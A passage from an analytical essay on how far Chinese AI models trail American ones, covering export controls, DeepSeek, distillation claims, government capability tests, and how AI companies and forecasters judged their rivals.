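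DeepSeek also had access to far more hardware than the run required. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had built two data centres for roughly $180 million, and that only four other Chinese companies, all big technology firms, then had as many chips. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the controls began.

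The cost of DeepSeek's V3 had been public for a month before investors reacted. On 27 January 2025, after DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's download chart, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss in American stock market history. Its shares recovered, and in July it became the first company worth $4 trillion. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Howard Lutnick, his nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had stolen American technology and evaded American chip controls. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

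### Did the controls fail?

Two years into the controls, a Chinese model came close to the best American one, and people who thought the controls had failed could point to it. The model was strong evidence that China was not years behind, but much weaker evidence that the controls had achieved nothing, because DeepSeek had used chips that were legal when Nvidia sold them. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, had failed repeatedly and had gone back to Nvidia's.

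It is more useful to ask how far behind China would have been without the controls, or with stricter ones. In ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. On past trends, that alone should put them about 13 months ahead.

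A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If the leading companies use four times as much computing power for training each year, and better methods make each unit three times as effective, their effective computing power grows twelvefold a year. A follower with a sixteenth as much would reach the leader's present position in log 16 ÷ log 12 = 1.1 years, or about 13 months. The controls account for only part of this gap, since American companies would have had more money for chips anyway.

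Others concluded that Washington had enforced the controls badly. In DeepSeek's case the rules were more at fault, because they had allowed H800 sales to China for a year. But smuggling did occur, and in December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries' data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on such rentals, and that the Chinese company Zhipu had allegedly delayed its releases as a result.

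If loose enforcement kept Chinese companies close, the gap should now widen. Tom's Hardware suggested it could grow to nine months, up from a September estimate of three to six. But over the same period American companies also made their models harder to distil and released much stronger ones, so a wider gap would not show which change had caused it.

Washington did not act as though chips would decide the race. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a far better chip than the H800, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. Some of his advisers argued that China would otherwise build its own chips sooner. They could still want the United States to stay ahead, but they were no longer counting on a chip shortage in China to keep it there.

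### Was R1 a copy, or cheap on trend?

DeepSeek denied in *Nature* that it had deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Copying o1's reasoning for R1 would have been harder, because OpenAI had hidden it. Other researchers soon got DeepSeek's reward method to work on small models, which supports the company's account.

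Better evidence of copying emerged later, mostly about other models. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that the most detailed report came from Anthropic, which had judged that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions to gather training data from its models. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the interactions. In September 2026 Anthropic, which competes with all four companies, reported that Alibaba had run a campaign of 151 million exchanges.

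Researchers disagree about how much distilling American models has helped Chinese developers. The Institute for Progress estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months that China should lose to its chip shortage. CNAS (2026), a security research institute in Washington, pointed out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can distil from that developer. By contrast, *GLM-5.3*, from the open-model newsletter Interconnects, does not treat distillation as the major factor, and its writer admits to having gone through "some of the same denial" about how good the Chinese models were.

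The copying explanation may soon be tested, because Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect anyone extracting it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but expects attackers to find ways around them. The test is imperfect because a model that writes software still has to show its code and the commands it gives, and a rival can train on those. Chinese laboratories can also learn from published research, buy last year's training data cheaply, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without any such help China would be 13 or 14 months behind.

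Some AI executives at the time favoured the last explanation, that costs had fallen on trend. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and R1 about 4.0 × 10²⁴, less than a fifth as many. R1 also scores higher on Epoch's index of general ability, at 139 to 126. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model as good as GPT-4 would have needed about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations by January 2025. DeepSeek used about 40% more than that and got a considerably better model. This was impressive work, perhaps somewhat ahead of the trend, but not far from it. Eleven days after R1's release, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small and cheap reasoning model that Epoch rates slightly above R1.

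The falling cost of training helps explain why R1 was cheap, but it does less to explain why a company with so few chips was only months behind OpenAI. Copying, old stocks of chips and good engineering probably all helped the company get that close. None of these explanations justifies the original forecast of a lead lasting years.

### Measuring the lag

Analysts usually measure the lag as the time since an American company released a model as good as the newest Chinese one. On Epoch's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, always well short of Raimondo's couple of years.

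In April 2026, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's newest model, V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) reported that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with American models about two months old.

CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It treated AI models as students and test questions as exam questions, and assumed that model *i* solves question *j* with probability

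*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ the question's difficulty. It then found the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of questions, giving equal weight to five fields. On the resulting scale, a model 200 points higher has about three times the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.

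How far behind V4 looks depends on the test. On the three mathematics tests, it slightly beat Opus 4.6, which was about two months old, but every model scored at least 90%, which left little room for a gap to show. On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another language, V4 scored 44%, Opus 4.6 60% and GPT-5.5 78%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, V4 scored 46%, Opus 4.6 63% and GPT-5.5 79%.

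CAISI has not published the questions in PortBench, its own test, and the ARC puzzles are also largely secret. Outsiders therefore cannot rerun the tests that separate the models most clearly, and DeepSeek cannot check whether they are fair. But secrecy also means that no developer can have trained on the questions. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it confirmed that it had set up V4 properly by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. V4 also did badly on a set of hacking problems that CAISI later described as public, although CAISI had to estimate part of that score.

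Trump's AI plan orders CAISI to evaluate Chinese models as part of an effort to advance American leadership. That goal might tempt CAISI to exaggerate the American lead or the Chinese threat, but other measurements are roughly consistent with its results.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, covers only hacking. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks, including one that requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, which Zhipu had released in June, matched American models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the networks. In 2025 the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

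The institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underrated them slightly. It also tested the models on fewer networks than short tasks, so it regards the network result as weaker evidence. It warned that the narrowing gap did not mean open models would soon repeat the latest American advances, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

| Models | Subject | Who measured | Lag behind comparable American models |
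|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models since 2023 | General ability | Research institute | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields | US government | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General ability | US government | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | US government | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | UK government | 4 to 7 months |

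The GLM-5.2 rows for the American government come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the model had "rocked the internet" by matching systems like Opus 4.8 on agentic tasks. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

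Reactions to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 were even further apart. According to The Wire China (2026), K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known front-end web development ranking within a day of its release, a first for a Chinese model. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* found K3 ahead of Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests Moonshot had published. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly worse than the best American models at hacking. Someone who saw only one of these results could reasonably have concluded that China had caught up, or that it was well behind.

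Percentages can mislead in the same way. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg analyst's finding that the best Chinese model trailed by only 3% on the LiveBench test, with DeepSeek at 81.1 and Anthropic at 83.4, down from 15% earlier in the year. But near the top of a test, a few points can represent many months of work, and only three of the 15 best models were Chinese. The following month, Tom's Hardware reported a much larger gap on another index, 65 points to 47, but the firm that runs it had just changed its method in a way that put Chinese models at a disadvantage.

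Release dates may also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk argues that OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to its estimate of China's lag, though nobody outside the companies can measure this difference well.

### The belief that China is about to win

After R1, some Americans went from one fixed belief to its opposite. In December 2026 Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, described in ChinaTalk a "but China" bundle of six claims that people use to argue against regulating AI in America. Three are about AI's inputs (talent, electricity and data) and three about its outputs (commercial use, the use of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy).

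The claim about talent relies on the number of Chinese science graduates and on famous researchers who have returned to China, such as Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin. Qian answers that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories also pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. This is good evidence against a large return of talent, but it does not cover people who never left, and 80,000 Hours reports that a growing share of China's best graduates stay to work in China.

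China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power is no help without chips to run on it. Qian also points out that China has less electricity per person, but that matters less because a data centre needs spare power nearby. Her argument about chips would weaken if Huawei's chips improved quickly, but Tom's Hardware found that Huawei's upcoming chip had half the memory and a small fraction of the speed of Nvidia's Rubin.

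The claim that a state that watches its citizens must have more training data is weak, because laboratories everywhere begin by training on much the same internet. Only about 1.1% of it is in Chinese, and large Chinese platforms close their content to outsiders. Companies now put more effort into the later stage of training, in which models practise specialised tasks. Qian cites estimates that this stage took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Surveillance footage is of little use for it, and Chinese laboratories still buy specialised training data.

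People who make the claims about commercial use, open models and spread through the economy often concede that America leads at the frontier, but they think China will win because it is better at using the technology. The figures on commercial use are evidence against this. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The Bloomberg analyst thought the Chinese industry might stay unprofitable until 2030 because more than 1,100 language models are competing on price.

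The claim about open-weight models is stronger. Stanford HAI, a university institute, calls Chinese open models unavoidable in global competition, and Lawfare, an American publication on security law, explains that developing countries choose them because they are cheap and users can control them. American companies use them too. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a *Bloomberg Businessweek* article, describes how Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching to a MiniMax model. But its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

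The price advantage also depends on which models and tasks are compared. In a *Businessweek* test, building an online coffee shop cost $48.99 with Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3, $4.35 with OpenAI's cheap model and $4.08 with an Alibaba model. CAISI compared V4 with an American model of similar ability and found that V4 was anywhere from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the task.

The claim about AI's spread through the economy has some basis in Chinese policy. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Beijing's goal was to use AI in factories, hospitals and government, not to reach AGI. As with Japan's Fifth Generation plan, though, having a goal does not mean achieving it. Qian thinks many people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, and Ding found China worse than the United States at spreading new technology.

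### What a measured lag leaves open

People who believe China will win can accept every figure in the table above and still say that the tests miss what matters, or that China has a hidden advantage that will soon show. Qian argues that the disagreement is really about how large a lead America needs. Amodei had written in September 2026 that democracies could slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China, and should keep that lead as large as possible. On a trip to Washington, Qian asked people how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, officials can treat any Chinese lag as too short, much as Soviet economists could say that any predicted crisis that had not arrived was merely late.

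Qian goes too far in saying that China is "nowhere close" to catching up. The best reason to worry is that seven months is a short time for a government to write a law or for companies to repair their software. A company cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, and users can strip out the safeguards. If Chinese open models soon reach the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, as 80,000 Hours expects, attackers could use them whether or not America still leads. The measured lag gives an estimate of when this might happen, and the British results suggest that the warning time in hacking has shortened.

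The number of Chinese companies is another reason for concern. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek have taken turns in the lead, so a policy that cripples one of them may do little to the rest. Anyone who credited R1 to one exceptional company should have revised that opinion by now.

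The argument against slowing down also depends on how much Chinese laboratories rely on American models, which nobody has settled. If they could keep their present pace without those models to learn from, a complete American halt of about seven months would use up the lead. If they depend heavily on American work, they would slow down too. ChinaTalk gives the example of American companies holding back each new model for six extra months. If distillation and similar help are worth six months or more to China, an estimate Interconnects would dispute, Chinese laboratories would fall back by about as much as the Americans had delayed, and the balance might hardly change. Restricting computing power in America would reduce the lead more, though ChinaTalk does not expect it to eliminate the lead.

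Recorded Future, a security company, judged in 2025 that Chinese models might sometimes outperform American ones but that China was unlikely to stay ahead. This is a sensible forecast for policymakers because it allows for a Chinese model topping a ranking for the first time without the race being over.

### Who gains from the race

The argument that China is close behind suits people who want different policies. Sacks used a lead of "six to nine months" to argue that every month counted, which is a reason not to burden American companies with rules. Anthropic attributes the narrow gap to loopholes in export controls and to distillation. It wants Washington to stop both, which would also weaken its competitors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China was going to win, while his company was lobbying to sell more chips there. According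 to El Financiero, warnings from American AI companies and policymakers have raised the possibility that the Trump administration will ban Chinese models, as OpenAI and Anthropic seek trillion-dollar valuations and lose some customers to cheaper Chinese rivals.

Belief in a large American lead helps people who want to slow AI down, because it makes a pause look safe. 80,000 Hours says openly that its account of China's dependence on American chips might change the minds of readers who think slowing down is too risky for America, and Qian wants to remove an obstacle to regulation. Knowing what each side wants does not show whose figure is right, as was also true of the American armed services and their missile counts. Independent testers can measure the lag to within a few months, but neither side has said what lag would change its mind.

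## What AI companies believed about their rivals, 2023–2026

AI companies forecast their rivals' progress too, and the forecasts affect how much they spend and what they sell. Management researchers have long studied how firms misjudge competitors. Zajac and Bazerman (1991), in *Blind Spots in Industry and Competitor Analysis*, argued that managers typically have blind spots about decisions their competitors have yet to make. They thought these blind spots could explain why industries build too much capacity, why new businesses fail and why companies overpay for acquisitions.

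Bazerman had earlier studied overpaying with the economist William Samuelson, using a bargaining problem. A company's shares are worth anything from $0 to $100 to its owners, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. Only the owners know the value. Many people offer between $50 and $75, which looks sensible because the average value to the owners is $50, but they overlook that the owners will sell only if the shares are worth no more than the offer to them. If the owners accept $60, the shares are worth $30 on average to them and $45 to the buyer. On average, the buyer loses a quarter of any accepted bid.

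An industry can overbuild when companies ignore their rivals' plans. If there is room for one more factory and five firms each decide to build it, the industry gets five. AI companies that order data centres to pull ahead may be forgetting that their rivals are ordering them too, though a company that expects demand to keep multiplying could reasonably build just as much.

### Polaroid's belief about film

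A theory of how an industry makes money is harder to correct than a blind spot about competitors, which managers can correct by asking what those competitors will do. Polaroid, the maker of instant cameras, had the harder problem. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) used the company to study how managers' beliefs affect a firm's response to new technology. Polaroid sold its cameras at or below cost and earned its profits on film. In Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, Gavetti recalls that its digital imaging group had a working prototype of a consumer digital camera by 1993, arguably the first with a million pixels. Senior managers could not reconcile a camera without film with their idea of the business, and moved the group to a digital X-ray machine, which flopped.

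According to Davies's *Polaroid*, a set of MIT lecture slides about the study, digital imaging made up more than 40% of Polaroid's research spending by 1989 and 66% by 1996. Polaroid didn't sell a digital camera until 1996, when it released one priced at $3,000 to $5,000. In 1997 it still earned over 90% of its revenue from established products, and it went bankrupt in 2001.

A company's spending is often better evidence of its beliefs than its statements, but Polaroid's research budget would have misled an outsider. Its managers accepted that photography was going digital and funded research into it, yet they did not accept that film would stop funding the rest of the business. The products they refused to sell were better evidence of their beliefs than the research budget was.

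The study covers one company, and the researchers knew it was struggling when they chose it. The managers also had a point, since phones later destroyed most of the market for digital cameras. Selling a digital camera three years earlier might not have saved Polaroid.

### Whether small budgets can compete

In June 2023, the investor Rajan Anandan asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in New Delhi whether an Indian start-up could build a foundation model, the kind of large general model that underlies ChatGPT. The budget in question was $10 million, according to *‘Not possible to build AI with $10 mn’* (Mathew, 2025). Altman answered that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", according to the news site DailyAI. Altman added that it was Anandan's job to try anyway, and that he believed both things.

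A Google engineer argued nearly the opposite in a memo that circulated inside the company in early April 2023 and leaked in May. He wrote that hobbyists and universities were doing with $100 and a 13-billion-parameter model what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* but said they disagreed with it. Bloomberg identified the engineer as Luke Sernau, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google and OpenAI struggling to keep up with open-source AI* (2023).

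They had started from LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights leaked in March 2023, and low-rank adaptation let them adjust it cheaply. A model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers, and a grid with 4,096 rows and columns holds 16.8 million of them. Low-rank adaptation leaves the grid unchanged and trains two narrow strips of numbers, which are multiplied together to produce a correction. If each strip is eight numbers wide, the two hold 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as the grid. Sernau thought that many small, quick improvements like these would overtake occasional giant training runs.

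One of Sernau's main examples was Vicuna, a $300 model that supposedly matched Google's chatbot, Bard. But the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4, a method Sernau himself called suspect. Koala, a $100 model from Berkeley, was better evidence. When people compared its answers with ChatGPT's, they preferred Koala's or had no preference more than half the time.

But those prices left out the cost of training the base model. Meta reported using about 135,000 hours of chip time to train the version of LLaMA that Vicuna started from. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek later assumed for its own chips, that training would cost about $270,000, or 900 times what Vicuna cost. Vicuna was also trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Sernau had shown that a small team could follow cheaply once someone else had paid for the first model, and Altman had not denied this.

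DeepSeek's V3 did not refute Altman's literal claim that a team with about $10 million could not build a competitive foundation model. The widely quoted cost of V3, about $6 million, covered only the final training run, and DeepSeek's owner had spent far more on hardware. But DeepSeek did refute the broader lesson many people had drawn, that nobody could get close to OpenAI without similar funding.

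Altman softened his position over the following days. On 27 January 2025 he called R1 "an impressive model" and promised much better ones from OpenAI, according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that four days later he told Reddit users that OpenAI would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years". Back in India on 5 February, he suggested that people had taken his 2023 remark out of context. Storyboard18, an Indian news site, quotes him saying that staying at the frontier of pre-trained models was still expensive, but that training small reasoning models was now "doable", though not cheap.

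The remark about a smaller lead is the most credible of these, because it was awkward for a company raising money. OpenAI did not become more frugal. Altman said computing power mattered more than ever, and on 31 March the company announced it had raised $40 billion. If Altman had strictly believed in big budgets, R1 should have made him doubt that extra spending would keep rivals away. He argued instead that cheaper models would make people use more AI, which justifies the same spending whether or not a rival catches up.

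### Anthropic's calculation

Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that DeepSeek's R1 gave him little reason to revise his views. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged that DeepSeek's V3 was worse than the American models of a year earlier, by about as much as if its training budget had been halved. On those assumptions, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much to train as the American models, so he called it "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve".

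Amodei wrote that Anthropic's comparable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had cost "a few $10M's" and declined to be more exact. The on-trend cost for V3, an eighth of Sonnet's, would be $3.75 million if Sonnet cost $30 million and about $5.6 million if it cost $45 million. DeepSeek reported $5.58 million. Whether V3 was slightly behind the trend or on it therefore depends on Sonnet's exact cost, which only Anthropic knows, and on the discount for quality that Amodei chose.

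His essay is still more useful than Altman's remarks, because it contains predictions that others can check:

- **Spending would rise.** Amodei expected companies to put the savings into smarter models. They did.
- **The chip gap would widen.** He guessed that DeepSeek had between a third and a half as many chips as a major American company, and expected the difference to grow greatly. The Institute for Progress later put the American advantage in computing power at about sixteenfold. The two figures measure different things, but the change is in the direction he predicted.
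- **Fewer companies would keep up.** He thought several companies could build good reasoning models only because the method was new, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true". By 2026 Moonshot, Zhipu and others had joined DeepSeek, though they still trailed the best American models.

In a January 2025 essay, Amodei put DeepSeek seven to ten months behind American models, and in April 2026 the American government measured a gap of about eight months. If chips mattered as much as he thought, a much wider chip gap should have left DeepSeek further behind. Anthropic says DeepSeek kept up through distillation and loopholes in the export controls. This may be right, but Amodei set aside reports of distillation in his essay, so his forecast did not allow for it.

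### Whether language models are a dead end

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, thought his company's rivals were spending their money on the wrong technology. In 2023 he called large language models an "off-ramp" on the road to human-level AI, which he defined as a system that understands the physical world, remembers, reasons and plans.

One of his arguments was that errors compound. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, that is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers. A model that caught and fixed 99 errors out of 100 would have about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 tokens. Reasoning models such as o1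 and R1 do go back over their mistakes, and by July 2026 OpenAI's agents could complete the long chain of steps needed to break into Hugging Face. The argument was reasonable for the models of 2022 but is now much weaker.

LeCun also argued that text leaves out most of what people know. In January 2022 he said that no text explains that when somebody pushes a table, an object on it moves too, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this. GPT-4 answered such questions easily the following year. Models also mostly answered related questions that nobody had published, which they should have failed if text lacked this sort of knowledge. Those results are stronger evidence against his argument than GPT-4's answer to his one example, since online discussion of that example may have supplied the answer.

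LeCun's main forecast, that language models will not reach human-level abilities, is much harder to test. Only a language model that reached them would refute it outright, much as only the shah's fall could refute the belief that he was safe. Newer systems combine a language model with outside tools and training on tasks whose answers can be checked. If one of them reached human level, LeCun could say that it was no longer the kind of system he had meant. He has a serious alternative, which is to train systems on video so that they learn to predict what will happen in the world. Someone could test his view sooner by naming abilities that such systems should have by a certain date and that language models should still lack.

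Meta did not act on LeCun's belief even while he worked there. It released a series of language models called Llama, and a separate product group built the later ones. In April 2025 Llama 4 disappointed many developers. That June Meta paid about $14 billion for a 49% share of the data company Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to run a new superintelligence laboratory. It also offered researchers at rival companies very large pay packages. In November LeCun announced that he was leaving to found a company that would pursue his approach. In April 2026 Meta released its first model under Wang, Muse Spark, which was also a language model.

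Meta therefore replaced people, and there is little sign that anyone changed their mind about the technology. Its leaders already believed in language models and had lost faith in the team building them. LeCun told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that he would not change his mind just because somebody at Meta thought he was wrong. That September, the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still did not consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence.

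Staff turnover can look like persuasion to outsiders. Suppose 20 of a laboratory's 100 researchers think language models are a dead end, and 15 of them leave. The share of sceptics falls from 20% to about 6%, though nobody has changed their mind and no new evidence has come in. An observer would be wrong to take the remaining researchers' agreement as a sign that the evidence for language models had improved.

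### Whether open models will catch up

Sernau also predicted, without giving a date, that open models would eventually surpass OpenAI's unless the company changed its policy. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry starting the following year. They did not do so in 2025, and by the end of that year Meta had stopped pursuing that goal with Llama.

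The gap between open and closed models is smaller than it was when Zuckerberg wrote. Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and in October 2025 that they were about three months behind on average. The best open-weight models of 2026 came from China, so the government tests of China's lag also measure this gap, which they put at six to eight months in general ability and four to seven in hacking. Epoch and the governments used different tests, so the rise from three months to six or eight may not be real. By all of these measures, open models have trailed the frontier by about a year or less.

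That record counts against the prediction that open models would fall steadily further behind, but only slightly against the prediction that they will eventually catch up. Sernau's commercial prediction, that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was comparable, has done worse. In the second quarter of 2026, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and OpenAI $6.7 billion, nearly all of it for access to closed models. Sernau could answer that a model six months behind is not comparable. In that case, his prediction applies only once the lag is much shorter, and he did not say how short.

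Google's leaders rejected the memo. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in the summer of 2023 that he thought it was genuine but disagreed with its conclusions. But Sernau had recommended publishing the weights of small models, and in February 2024 Google did so with a family of models called Gemma, while keeping its strongest models closed.

OpenAI moved the same way the next year. In January 2025 Altman told Reddit users that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, but that not all his colleagues agreed and openness was not their highest priority. On 31 March, the same day as OpenAI's $40 billion fundraising, he announced its first open-weight model since GPT-2 in 2019. *Why OpenAI caved to open-source on the same day* (Goldman, 2025) reported that industry insiders saw several causes besides DeepSeek. Some banks did not want customer data to leave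 their own computers, and some manufacturers wanted AI inside equipment with no internet connection. OpenAI could not sell to either group through ChatGPT. It also wanted to win developers away from Meta.

Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks told Goldman that OpenAI would release something big, but not big enough to compete with its own paid products. In August, OpenAI published the weights of two models. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes the larger one as nearly level with o4-mini, a small model OpenAI had been selling since April. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, a stronger model, without publishing its weights. The company had accepted that open models were worth having, but not that they would match closed ones.

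Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published, and the company kept the weights of Muse Spark private. It then published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026. The Chinese company Alibaba has published many models but has also kept some of its largest private, including Qwen3-Max.

The gap between open and closed models may persist partly because companies have more to lose by giving a model away as they near the frontier, so some of the developers best able to close the gap stop publishing their models. Moonshot is a counterexample, since it published Kimi K3, which beat the best closed models on some tests.

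### What makes a company change course

Companies learn from customers how they compare with their rivals far more often than governments learn this from events. By mid-2026, OpenAI's revenue had fallen behind Anthropic's, and OpenAI could not dismiss this as its rival's propaganda. In late September it launched a model at a fifth of the price of its flagship. Soviet leaders also had American output figures, but they could ignore them for a decade without running out of money. However, customers' choices show only which product they prefer now, so they could not show Meta whether LeCun was right about the next ten years.

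Investors are less reliable at correcting the belief that very large budgets will win, because many of them have bet on it. Shares in SoftBank, a partner of OpenAI, fell 4.7% as markets reacted to DeepSeek, according to The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI*. Two months later, SoftBank led the $40 billion investment in OpenAI. OpenAI's operating loss reached $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so it depends on investors who hold this belief. They would probably have punished OpenAI more for cutting back than for spending too much.

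Staff who disagree with a company can join a competitor or start one, which Varga's economists in Moscow could not do. Sernau thought secrecy was pointless because rivals kept hiring Google's senior researchers and could be assumed to know whatever Google knew. Such moves spread ideas between companies faster than spies spread them between governments, but they also leave each company with fewer people who disagree with it. Meta, for example, lost its most prominent sceptic when LeCun left to test his theory at a company he started.

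Executives also gain from what they say about rivals. Whatever Altman meant by his remark in New Delhi, it could discourage competitors. After R1, he used DeepSeek's success to argue for more computing power, and Amodei used it to argue for stricter export controls. LeCun, then at Meta, which released the open Llama models, wrote that it showed open models were overtaking proprietary ones. Each had held his position before DeepSeek released R1. They may all have been sincere, but R1 cannot have been strong evidence for all three positions.

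A company can play down a rival to one audience and play it up to another. According to Bilal (2025), OpenAI proposed bans on DeepSeek and other Chinese models to the White House on 13 March 2025, six weeks after Altman promised to outdo them. That month, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that open models would spread democratic AI and that closed ones protected America's strategic advantage. Rao thought the company was "talking out of both sides".

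Stock market listings may produce somewhat better evidence, because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares. Gulf News reported that Anthropic was aiming to list as early as November 2026. However, lawyers add warnings freely, because a company is more likely to get into trouble for leaving out a risk than for including one that never materialises. A warning that rivals are dangerous is therefore weak evidence of what executives expect. A figure for the company's lead, with the date by which it expected to lose that lead, would be much stronger evidence.

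## Experiments in changing forecasters' minds about AI

Company executives rarely give dates or probabilities when they talk about rivals, so it is hard to tell when evidence has changed their minds. Since 2022 researchers have asked people with opposed views of AI to write down probabilities, argue for weeks, and then write down probabilities again. These experiments were about how fast AI would improve and how dangerous it would be, not whether a particular rival would fall behind. But many participants reasoned from a general theory of how the world changes, as people who make ideological forecasts do.

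### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or disease, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the title in Tetlock's earlier tournaments, and the others did so on a public forecasting website.

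Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams of only specialists or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's reasoning. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the institute rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were supposed to lead them to agree on good predictions.

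The institute could not award prizes in 2022 for correct forecasts about 2100, so it scored participants on the distant questions partly by how well they predicted other people's answers. This rewarded them for understanding the other side, but not for agreeing with it.

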